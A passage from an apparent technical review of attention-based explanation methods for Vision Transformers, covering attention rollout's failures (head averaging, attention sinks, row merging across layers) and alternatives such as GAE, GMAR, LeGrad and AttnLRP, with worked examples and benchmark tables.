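Suppose a layer has eight heads. In seven of them, [CLS] puts all its weight on a patch of sky, whose value adds only 0.01 to the dog score each time. In the eighth, [CLS] puts all its weight on the dog, whose value adds 1. (Softmax weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, but they can come very close.)

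The sky contributes 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and the dog contributes 1, which is 93% of the total. But the averaged attention matrix gives the dog a weight of 1/8 = 0.125 and the sky a weight of 0.875, so a heatmap of these weights makes the sky seven times as hot as the dog.

Part of this error comes from ignoring the values, which would mislead even with one head, but averaging adds a separate error. For example, suppose a layer has two heads and two patches, with head 1 attending only to patch 1 and head 2 only to patch 2. Either patch would add 2 to the dog score through head 1's projection and 0 through head 2's. The true contributions are therefore 2 from patch 1 and 0 from patch 2. Averaging gives each patch an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, so its contribution across the two heads becomes 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The total is right but the split between the patches is wrong, even though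 this calculation includes the values.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

In trained transformers, several heads can attend strongly to an uninformative part of an image, such as a patch of sky. Each row of an attention matrix must sum to one, so a head has to assign its full attention weight even when it has nothing useful to add. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens.

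Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds of attention sink that produce the same bright column in the attention matrix. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it leaves the residual path almost unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

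They also prove that a head can produce a near-zero output by attending mostly to a single sink only if the sink's value vector is small. If every token puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and every value vector has length at most $V$, then the sink's value vector has length at most $(\delta + \epsilon V)/(1-\epsilon)$. With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output of length at most 0.1, and value vectors of length at most 1, this limit is about 0.16.

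In the largest DINOv2 model, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, which is consistent with null sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, consistent with the broadcast pattern. Sinks also concentrated in certain heads. In the next largest DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. A plain average gives such an idle head the same weight as a working one.

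Fesser and colleagues tested what the sinks do by changing the sinks' values and measuring the effect on the final patch tokens. Setting a sink's value to zero made little difference for null sinks but a large difference for broadcast sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with the sink value from another photograph had a much smaller effect than setting it to zero. Broadcast sinks therefore affect the computation, but largely in the same way whatever the photograph shows. A heatmap that highlights such a patch gives little information about that part of the picture, even if the heatmap is numerically correct. The experiment measured patch representations, so it doesn't show how much the sinks affect class scores.

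In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found patch tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in background areas with little detail. They concluded that the network reuses these tokens for internal computation. They then trained networks with register tokens to take over that computation, which made both the feature maps and the attention maps smoother.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) re-tested this account and confirmed part of it. In the largest DINOv2 model, the unusual patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little information. The original paper had treated bright spots in the attention map and long token vectors as the same thing, but in the next largest model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that dominated the attention map without having long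 vectors. They also found long vectors in small models, such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, so model size alone doesn't explain them. Token vector length therefore doesn't reliably identify the patches that will distort a rollout map.

Fesser and colleagues and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) both conclude that registers move sinks rather than remove them. In a DINOv2 model with registers, most of the sink attention went to the registers, and most of these register sinks had short value vectors. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the neurons that create the long vectors in an existing network.

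Moving the sink to a register improves the map because the software drops the register columns before drawing the grid. If the seven idle heads attended to a register instead of the sky, a one-layer map would show only the dog. But in a deeper network, rollout would distribute the register's weight of 0.875 among the patches the register had attended to in earlier layers. The map would highlight those patches even though the register contributed almost nothing to [CLS].

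Some networks give each head a learned gate that can scale down its output directly. In a ViT-L that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced null sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The gate isn't part of the attention matrix, so rollout would still include a head in its average even if the head's gate was shut.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found a similar gap between attention map and output in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the models with full attention, removing a visual sink changed the map but left the answers nearly the same. The freed attention went to a sink among the text tokens instead of the relevant object.

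### Mean, maximum and minimum

Some rollout software lets the user combine heads by taking the largest or smallest weight for each pair of tokens instead of the mean. For the eight heads above, the three rules give:

| | Dog | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the dog score | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Mean of the heads | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

Taking the mean across heads assumes that they all pass on equally useful information. Taking the maximum assumes that a patch is important if any one head attends to it strongly. This preserves a dog that only one head attended to, but it also keeps an attention sink at full strength. Taking the minimum assumes that every head attends to whatever matters, so it removes anything that only a single specialised head picked up.

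The choice of mean, maximum or minimum also changes the weight of the residual path. The row sums to 1 under the mean, 2 under the maximum and 0 under the minimum. If the software then adds the identity matrix and rescales the row, attention accounts for half of the total under the mean, as is usual in rollout, but two thirds under the maximum and none under the minimum.

Another common option is to set the lowest weights, for example the bottom 90%, to zero before multiplying the layers. This assumes that low weights are noise. In the example, the mean gives the dog the lower weight, so discarding the lower of the two would leave only the sky. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that reduced rollout's noise by filtering out excessively strong activations, which assumes nearly the opposite. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses statistical filtering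 to improve attention-based maps. None of these filters can distinguish a sink from an object by weight alone, because the two differ in their value vectors.

### Why every class gets the same map

Rollout can't distinguish classes because the network computes the attention matrices before it applies the classifier's weights for any class.

To separate the classes, a method needs to know what each head passed on and whether it points towards the class. Suppose again that everything after the attention step is linear, and let the column vector $u_c$ hold the weights that turn the layer's output into the score for class $c$. Through head $h$, patch $j$ then contributes

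$$A^h_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\,\big(z_j M_h u_c\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the patch's normalised token. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the class score with respect to that attention weight. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient therefore gives the contribution exactly in this simplified layer, with the values, the head's projection and the class all included.

Researchers in language processing had already argued over whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must take the rest of the model into account.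 They also found that the alternative attention weights, even where they could be found, performed poorly on a simple diagnostic. Both papers tested recurrent networks, so neither settles the matter for Vision Transformers. The formula above shows only that attention weights are one factor in what raises a class score, and that without the other factor they can rank patches in the wrong order. For instance, moving attention from one patch to another with the same value changes the map but not the output.

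### Chefer's two methods

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the plain average of the heads. Their method, often known as Transformer Attribution, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays constant. The method has four steps:

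1. Propagate relevance for the chosen class back through the network and record the relevance $R_h$ of every entry in each head's attention matrix.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla A_h$ of the class score with respect to the same entries.
3. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across the layers and take the [CLS] row, as in rollout.

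In symbols, rollout's head average becomes

$$\bar A = I + \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\big)^+,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $^+$ removes negative values.

Standard LRP had two problems that needed fixing first. In a matrix multiplication, it assigns the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles. On the residual path, relevance values can become very large. If the two branches carry 101 and −100, their sum is 1, but LRP assigns them relevances of 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues introduced a normalisation that assigns them about 0.502 and 0.498 instead. This keeps the numbers stable, but it gives positive total relevance to the branch that lowered the sum.

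They tested the method by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. In the positive test the hottest pixels go first, so lower is better. In the negative test the coldest go first, so higher is better. Their comparisons and ablations on ViT-Base help to separate the weighting of attention from the multiplication of layers:

| Map | Positive test | Negative test | Segmentation mean IoU |
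|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Gradient times relevance, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Rollout, all layers | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Gradient times relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The new weights improved the positive score by 6.0 points in the last layer and by 3.0 points across all layers. With these weights, the last layer alone beat rollout across all twelve layers on the positive test and on segmentation, though rollout did slightly better on the negative test. The weights include values and class information as well as differences between heads, so the gains don't show how much averaging alone hurts the results.

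In the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method. The later version, GAE, replaces the relevance with the attention matrix itself:

$$\bar A = \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each update multiplies it by $I + \bar A$. In the eight-head example, the averaged product is 0.125 for the dog and 0.00875 for the sky, in the correct ratio of 1 to 0.07.

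GAE needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a separate backward rule for each type of layer. On ViT-Base, GAE scored 17.32 on the positive test, slightly worse than Transformer Attribution, and 54.61 on the negative test, slightly better. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary here. Using the labelled class instead of the predicted one improved GAE's scores to 16.72 and 55.67, but rollout produces the same map for either class.

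Both methods keep rollout's identity matrix for the residual path, but its effective weight is no longer one half. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries of the averaged matrix small. If they are around 0.01, a route with two attention steps contributes about 0.0001, so the map is close to the sum of the weighted [CLS] rows from each layer. The relative influence of these indirect routes also depends on the scale of the class score. Doubling all the classifier's weights would double the gradients and increase that influence, although the predicted class would stay the same.

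Achtibat and colleagues object that these methods show only positive evidence. They also argue that multiplying gradients by relevance approximates a squared contribution, so two patches that added 2 and 1 to the score would appear in a ratio of 4 to 1. GAE avoids the squaring but still discards negative evidence. It can also do badly on other networks. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024) shows a poor GAE map of a newt from EVA Large, a bigger Vision Transformer, though a single picture is weak evidence.

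### GMAR: one weight per head

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) stays closer to rollout, but replaces the equal weights in rollout's average over heads with gradient-based ones. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention weights, then summarises each head's gradients by either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Dividing each head's result by the total over all heads gives weights that sum to one.

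This number measures how strongly the score would respond to changes in a head's attention, which can differ from what the head contributed. In the eight-head example, suppose the dog's value would add 1 to the score in every head, including the seven that don't attend to the dog. All eight heads have the same gradients, so GMAR returns the plain average, with the dog at 0.125. If the dog's value is large only in the eighth head, that head gets most of the weight and the dog scores about 0.94. Because the number has no sign, a head that strongly lowers the class score also gets a large weight. GMAR still uses attention to measure contribution within each head, so a head that attends to both the dog and the cat can't help separate them.

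The published algorithm also handles the residual path differently from rollout. It multiplies by the next layer's weighted attention and only then adds $\alpha I$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the residual. Starting from the identity matrix, two layers give

$$A_1 A_2 + \alpha A_2 + \alpha I, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad A_2 A_1 + \alpha A_2 + \alpha A_1 + \alpha^2 I$$

for a product of $A_\ell + \alpha I$ in rollout's order. The term $\alpha A_1$ is missing. It represents what a token gathered in the first layer and then carried past the second on the residual path.

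Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on a ViT-Large they had fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, which contains 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. Average drop is the percentage by which the class score falls when the network receives only the highlighted part of the image.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
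| Rollout | 25.78 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beat rollout on every measure, but by less than 0.2 points on insertion. Grad-CAM still had the best deletion score. Weighting whole heads gave a modest improvement on this one model and dataset.

### LeGrad: gradients without attention weights

LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues, builds its map from the gradients of the attention weights instead of the weights themselves. For each layer, it averages the output tokens, applies the classifier to that average, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's attention matrices. It sets negative gradients to zero, averages over heads and query tokens, and drops [CLS]. Like rollout, LeGrad weights all heads equally, but it averages over layers to produce the final heatmap, so it needs neither rollout's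 multiplication nor its identity matrix.

Dropping the attention weights removes many sinks. Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention often highlights a few background patches and that GAE's maps contain similar spots. Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.01, while an ordinary patch has an attention weight of 0.005 and a gradient of 1. GAE multiplies the two values, giving 0.009 for the sink and 0.005 for the patch, while LeGrad uses only the gradients, 0.01 and 1. LeGrad's map looks cleaner, but in a linear layer GAE's products are the actual contributions.

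LeGrad, like Grad-CAM, ranks the patches in the two-patch example in the wrong order. The gradients with respect to the attention weights are 1 and 4, so LeGrad rates the second patch four times as high as the first, although the first contributed more. GAE's product gives the correct order. LeGrad measures how much the score would rise if a patch received more attention, rather than how much the patch contributed.

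LeGrad did at least as well as GAE on removal tests. Using the labelled class on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, Bousselham and colleagues report positive and negative scores of 14.13 and 56.43 for LeGrad, against 16.75 and 55.70 for GAE. On an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, trained on image-caption pairs, they measured both removal and localisation. The table uses the predicted class for the removal tests. TextSpan, one of the baselines, compares a CLIP model's intermediate features with a text description.

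| Method | Mean IoU | Mean average precision | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.64 | 74.47 | 23.03 | 44.36 |
| GAE | 47.47 | 78.29 | 18.66 | 47.91 |
| TextSpan | 40.26 | 81.40 | 15.10 | 50.92 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 82.49 | 15.06 | 50.24 |

LeGrad's mean IoU was 18 points above TextSpan's, but the two were nearly equal on the removal tests. To compute IoU, Bousselham and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as object. This threshold probably accounts for much of the gap, because one extremely hot patch pushes the rest of the map below it. LeGrad led by only one point on average precision, which uses no fixed threshold. The IoU figures are therefore good evidence that LeGrad avoids isolated hot spots, but weaker evidence that it explains the network better.

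Gradients don't remove every attention sink. On SigLIP, all the methods Bousselham and colleagues tested highlighted the same background regions whatever the text prompt. They computed an extra map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked every location where that map exceeded 0.8.

In an ablation of LeGrad on ViT-L/14, using the intermediate features from every layer helped more than removing negative gradients. With only the last layer's features and negative gradients kept, the positive score was 20.80. Removing negative gradients improved it to 19.95, using every layer's features improved it to 16.80, and doing both improved it to 15.23.

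### AttnLRP: following the values, normalisation and MLP

Achtibat and colleagues return to relevance propagation but drop rollout's matrix product altogether. AttnLRP sends relevance back from the class score to the pixels through every operation in the network. Its general rule, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)},$$

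where $x_i$ are an operation's inputs, $f_j$ its outputs and $R_j$ the relevance arriving at each output. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it added. An activation function such as GELU has one input for each output, so the relevance passes through unchanged. Where attention weights multiply values, each factor gets half the credit.

Relevance therefore reaches a patch through each head's own values and projections, and there is no need to average heads. In the eight-head example, the dog's and the sky's values receive relevance in the ratio 1 to 0.07. The table sets out how much of rollout remains in each method:

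| Method | Heads | Residual path | Value vectors | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Equal average of attention | Identity matrix, fixed half | Ignored | Multiplied |
| Transformer Attribution | Average of positive gradient times relevance | Identity matrix | Through gradient and relevance | Multiplied |
| GAE | Average of positive gradient times attention | Identity matrix | Through the gradient | Multiplied |
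| GMAR | Average weighted by gradient size | Identity matrix times $\alpha$ | Only through head weights | Multiplied |
| LeGrad | Equal average of positive gradients | No separate term | Through the gradient | Averaged |
| AttnLRP | Separate relevance for each head | Share in proportion to its contribution | Direct | Relevance passed back step by step |

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLP. AttnLRP also covers the MLP and layer normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a closely related version as input times gradient, with a changed backward pass at activation functions, attention and normalisation. LibraGrad takes the same approach but changes the gradients differently.

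The softmax has no obviously correct rule for propagating relevance. AttnLRP uses $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j)$, where $x_i$ are the match scores between the query and keys, $s_i$ are the resulting attention weights and $R'_i$ is the relevance arriving at each weight. For match scores of 2.2 and 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If all the relevance arrives at the first weight, the match scores receive 0.22 and 0. The rule assigns the other 0.78 to a hidden constant, because softmax gives every token some weight even when all match scores are zero. Adding 2 to both match scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become 0.42 and −0.20. CDAM's scores have the same weakness.

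Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives they tested, both on Vision Transformers and on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5. It also avoids the checkerboard look of rollout maps, which have only one value per patch. Relevance maps were much noisier for Vision Transformers than for language models, so for Vision Transformers AttnLRP uses a variant of the linear rule that favours positive contributions. With this variant, the map no longer divides the score strictly in proportion to what each input added.

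Another gap, identified in *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), is that existing LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to a token's position vector, which breaks the rule that total relevance must stay constant. Some of the evidence for a class can come from a patch's position, and a map that assigns relevance only to image content misses that evidence.

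## Multiplying attention across many layers

Each time rollout multiplies in another layer, it averages the rows of the matrix built so far, which makes them more alike. After enough layers, the [CLS] row is nearly the same as every patch's row, so the heatmap shows almost nothing specific to [CLS]. Trained Vision Transformers can keep their patch tokens distinct even when rollout's rows are nearly identical, so the similarity between rows comes from rollout's simplifications.

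### Why the rows become alike

Adding a layer to rollout multiplies the current matrix on the left by a new rollout factor. Row $i$ of the result is a weighted average of the old rows, with weights from row $i$ of the factor. The largest difference between two rows can therefore shrink but never grow.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures this largest difference. For a matrix $P$ whose rows each sum to one,

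$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} \sum_k |P_{ik} - P_{jk}|.$$

This coefficient is the share of weight that must move to turn one row of a matrix into another, measured for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients.

Suppose two tokens have attention rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The rows differ by 0.3 in each entry, so the coefficient is 0.3. Averaging with the identity gives the rollout factor, whose rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.85) and whose coefficient is 0.65. With only two tokens the coefficients multiply exactly, so the product of twelve such layers has a coefficient of $0.65^{12} \approx 0.006$. The rollout's rows are then about (0.432, 0.568) and (0.426, 0.574). The first token's final row gives more weight to the second token, even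 though the first token attended mostly to itself in every layer.

How fast this happens depends on the residual weight. If attention's share in each layer were 1/11 instead of one half, each layer's coefficient would be 0.936, and the product over twelve layers would still be 0.45.

### What a small coefficient implies

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, proved that a rollout $R$ with a small coefficient is close to a matrix whose rows are all the same. Such a matrix has rank one. For $n$ tokens, the common row $v$ is the average of the rollout's rows, and

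$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R), \qquad v_j = \frac1n\sum_i R_{ij}.$$

With a coefficient of 0.006 and the 197 tokens of ViT-Base, no row differs from $v$ by more than about 0.012 in total. The [CLS] heatmap is therefore nearly the same as $v$, which ranks patches by the total weight they receive from all tokens. A patch that many other tokens attend to can score high even if [CLS] hardly attended to it.

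Under the theorem, a rollout map can still have sharp hot spots, even if the map is the same for every token. The coefficient is zero if every row is uniform, but it is also zero if every row puts all its weight on the same patch.

### How much one layer can do

Biccari and colleagues also bound the coefficient of the whole product by looking at each layer's attention matrix separately:

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \kappa(\hat A_\ell) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1+\kappa(A_\ell)}{2}.$$

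In the two-token example, the bound for one layer is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, which equals the actual coefficient. But the identity term can also erase the difference between two rows. If two tokens attend only to each other, their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the coefficient is 1. Mixing in the identity turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), so the coefficient drops to 0 in a single layer, although the bound is 1. In a real network, the value projection would usually change what each token receives, so the tokens would not have to become identical.

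A single layer can cause such a complete loss only when there are very few tokens. Biccari and colleagues proved that a rollout factor's coefficient is at least $(n-2)/(2(n-1))$, which is 0 for two tokens but 0.497 for 197. The layerwise bound doesn't prove that the rows of every deep rollout merge, because if the attention coefficients approach 1 quickly enough in later layers, the bound stays above zero however many layers there are.

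Rola worked out when the bound for one layer is exact. In at least one pair of maximally different tokens, each token must attend to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Among patch tokens, this held in 24,566 of 24,576 image–layer combinations for three DINOv2 models, compared with 24–30% of random matrices. It held in 91% of cases for DeiT-B and 64% for a supervised ViT-B/16, where most failures were small. The swap is therefore an extreme case and weak evidence about typical image transformers.

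### Deeper networks that predict age

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, each with its own token. They trained networks of 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, with three random starts for each depth. The table gives the coefficient of the rollout averaged over the test set, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in age that the network predicted.

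| Layers | Coefficient | One half per layer | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The third column shows the coefficient that rollout would have if all rows of each attention matrix were identical. In that case, only the identity term keeps rollout's rows different, and it halves their difference at each layer. The measured coefficients are close to these values, so the fixed weight of one half largely determines how fast the coefficient falls. It fell by a factor of about 100,000 between 3 and 20 layers, while the predictions stayed about equally good.

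Biccari and colleagues compared the common row $v$ in trained and randomly initialised networks. Its total distance from a uniform row was between 0.13 and 0.16 in the trained networks and about 0.018 in the untrained ones. Training changed which measurements get more weight in rollout, although moving 7 or 8% of the weight would make even the trained row uniform. The researchers did not compare the coefficients of the two groups, so the experiment cannot show whether training makes the rows merge faster. Nearly uniform attention would be enough to merge the rows in an untrained network.

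Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout's ranking of the 72 measurements with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. On average, the two methods shared 50–78% of their top six measurements, depending on depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Over all 72, however, the rank correlation was close to zero. SHAP is not a ground truth, and the data come from one group of people, so this is only weak evidence about faithfulness. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

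### Rank collapse in the network itself

The corresponding failure in a real network is rank collapse, in which all token vectors become the same. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens extremely fast in a network made only of attention layers, if the weights are small enough. As the tokens become more similar, so do their attention rows, which then mix the tokens even faster. Reducing the differences between tokens from 1,000 to 1 might take only two or three layers, compared with about a dozen for an ordinary product of row-stochastic matrices.

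Residual paths counteract this. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike. The test exaggerates the effect of attention alone, because the MLPs then received inputs unlike any in their training.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that residual paths generally prevent rank collapse even without MLPs, and that layer normalisation leaves the rank unchanged under mild conditions. But rank doesn't measure how close the rows are. The rows (0.432, 0.568) and (0.426, 0.574) are almost identical, yet they form a matrix of full rank. Rollout includes a residual path, and its rows still become nearly identical.

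Dong and colleagues also split small trained networks into routes that use attention in some layers and the residual path in the others. In three tasks, such as sorting letters, routes with a single attention step predicted fairly well on their own, while routes with many did little better than guessing. Rollout gives most of its weight to routes with many attention steps. Across twelve layers, it weights 4,096 routes equally, and only 13 of them, or 0.3%, use attention at most once. If attention instead had a weight of 18.8% in each layer, the average share that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, those 13 routes would get about 31% of the total weight.

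### DINOv2 and the average over images

Rola computed rollouts for 512 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. The table compares the coefficient of the rollout averaged over all photographs with the average of the layerwise bounds for the individual photographs.

| Model | Layers | Averaged rollout | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
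| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

The bounds are five to thirty times too high, even though nearly every single-layer estimate in them is exact. One reason is that the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients, because the two tokens that differ most in one layer need not differ most in the next.

The other reason is that an averaged rollout can be flatter than the rollout of any single image. Suppose one photograph gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and another gives the same rows in reverse order. Each rollout has a coefficient of 0.8, but every entry in their average is 0.5, so its coefficient is 0. Single layers of DINOv2-B show this effect. Attention averaged over photographs had coefficients between 0.19 and 0.78, while the median for individual photographs was between 0.43 and 0.94.

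A value of 0.0022 therefore doesn't describe a typical photograph. The bounds are more useful because no photograph's coefficient can exceed its own bound. In DINOv2-L, the average coefficient of individual rollouts is at most 0.065, so the rows nearly merge for typical photographs. For the two smaller models, the bounds are 0.44 and 0.36, so the rows could still differ substantially. Rola's main analysis also removes [CLS] and the register tokens and rescales the remaining rows, so these figures measure how similar the patches' rows are to each other but don't directly measure how far the [CLS] row differs from them.

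DINOv2-L's patch tokens stay distinct enough to outline objects, so the near-collapse is an artifact of rollout. Even if a later step could amplify the tiny remaining differences, it would have to be in the value projections, the MLPs or another part that rollout omits, so the near-collapse would still be due to rollout's omissions.

### Replacing the fixed residual weight

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the fixed half accounts for much of the problem. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, they studied language models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In these models, repeated multiplication moves the weight towards the first token, which can attend only to itself. They proved that, under certain limits on the network's parameters, any fixed positive attention share eventually moves all the weight to that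 token. The weight stays spread out only if the shares shrink fast enough with depth for their sum to remain finite.

For real models, they measured attention's share $\lambda$ in each layer from the lengths of the vectors before and after it:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{after}}\rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn}\rVert - \lVert X_{\text{before}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{after}}\rVert}.$$

The share is zero if attention adds nothing. If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the share is about 0.05.

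They then compared the rollout's distribution over word positions with a gradient-based one, in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The error is the average distance that weight would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.62 without a residual path, only slightly lower at 0.60 with the fixed half, and 0.09 with the measured shares.

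This is strong evidence about average position profiles in language models. It doesn't show that the same correction would find the right patches in a photograph, where every token can attend to every other and content matters more than position.

### Starting from later layers

Another remedy is to multiply fewer layers. In the two-token example, multiplying only the last six of the twelve layers gives a coefficient of $0.65^6 \approx 0.075$ instead of 0.006.

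SkipPLUS, by Mehri, also replaces the product with a sum. It applies an explanation method to the network from the middle layer onwards, repeats this starting from each later layer, and adds up the maps. A related version, PLUS, starts from the first layer. For plain attention, adding the layers' maps avoids the merging caused by multiplication. Averaging the twelve identical attention matrices in the example would leave the coefficient at 0.3.

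Mehri gave a different reason for using a sum, which is that multiplying many small numbers leaves a map of zeros. Multiplying ALTI's contributions as rollout does produced almost empty maps on a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches and did worse than random order. Plain rollout avoids this problem because its rows always sum to one.

The reason for skipping layers was that DecompX produced noisy maps when it began at the first layer and better ones when it began later. DecompX is a successor to GlobEnc and ALTI that carries each token's contribution through the network without rollout. Mehri dropped the early layers one at a time and found two good places to start the sum, the first layer and the middle one. The best starting point for a single run of DecompX was harder to choose, so this is one advantage of adding up several runs.

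Mehri tested the methods on two ImageNet classifiers and a network for bone X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS performed best overall, although another method that sums over layers matched it on the insertion tests for EVA Large. Both PLUS and SkipPLUS improved the methods that had relied on rollout. These results support the change in practice, but most of the gain could come from the sum, from leaving out noisy layers, or from better estimates of contributions within each layer.

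When the calculation starts at a later layer, a hot cell shows that the token in that position mattered from that layer onwards, but not where in the photograph its evidence came from. The same is true of CDAM. Summing plain attention maps also loses indirect routes, such as one from patch 2 through patch 1 to [CLS], which rollout's multiplication was meant to capture.

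## Architectures with windows, pooled tokens, two modalities or no attention matrix

Grad-CAM and rollout depend on different parts of a network, so a design that suits one often breaks the other. Grad-CAM works best when the classifier averages a spatial grid, whether convolutions or attention produced it. Rollout needs square attention matrices over one fixed list of tokens, with a plain residual path connecting the layers. Many current networks fail at least one of rollout's requirements. Researchers can often extend the rollout formula to cover these networks, but each extension adds an assumption about how information moved.

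### Swin: attention inside windows

The Swin Transformer computes attention only within small square windows of patches. Every other layer shifts the windows so information can cross their borders. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* describes, the network has four stages, and a patch-merging step between stages joins each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this shrinks the grid from 56 by 56 tokens to 7 by 7. Swin has no [CLS] token. Its classifier normalises the 49 final tokens, averages them and applies a linear layer.

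This is the same readout that CAM uses. If the target layer is the output of the final layer normalisation, all cells in a channel have the same gradient, and Grad-CAM equals CAM apart from scale and the ReLU. This result does not depend on convolutions, so the wafer-inspection paper predicted that Swin would pair with Grad-CAM rather than rollout, although Swin is a transformer.

The equality holds only at that tensor. Layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation, so the gradients one step earlier differ between cells, and averaging them discards the differences. HiResCAM gives almost zero in every cell at that earlier step, for the same reason that CDAM failed on unnormalised tokens.

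Swin's final cells are also coarse, at 32 by 32 pixels each. The wafer images were only 64 pixels wide, which left a grid of 2 by 2. The usual window of 7 by 7 tokens covers the whole final grid of a 224-pixel photograph, so attention in the last stage is global, as in ViT, and the cells are not strictly local.

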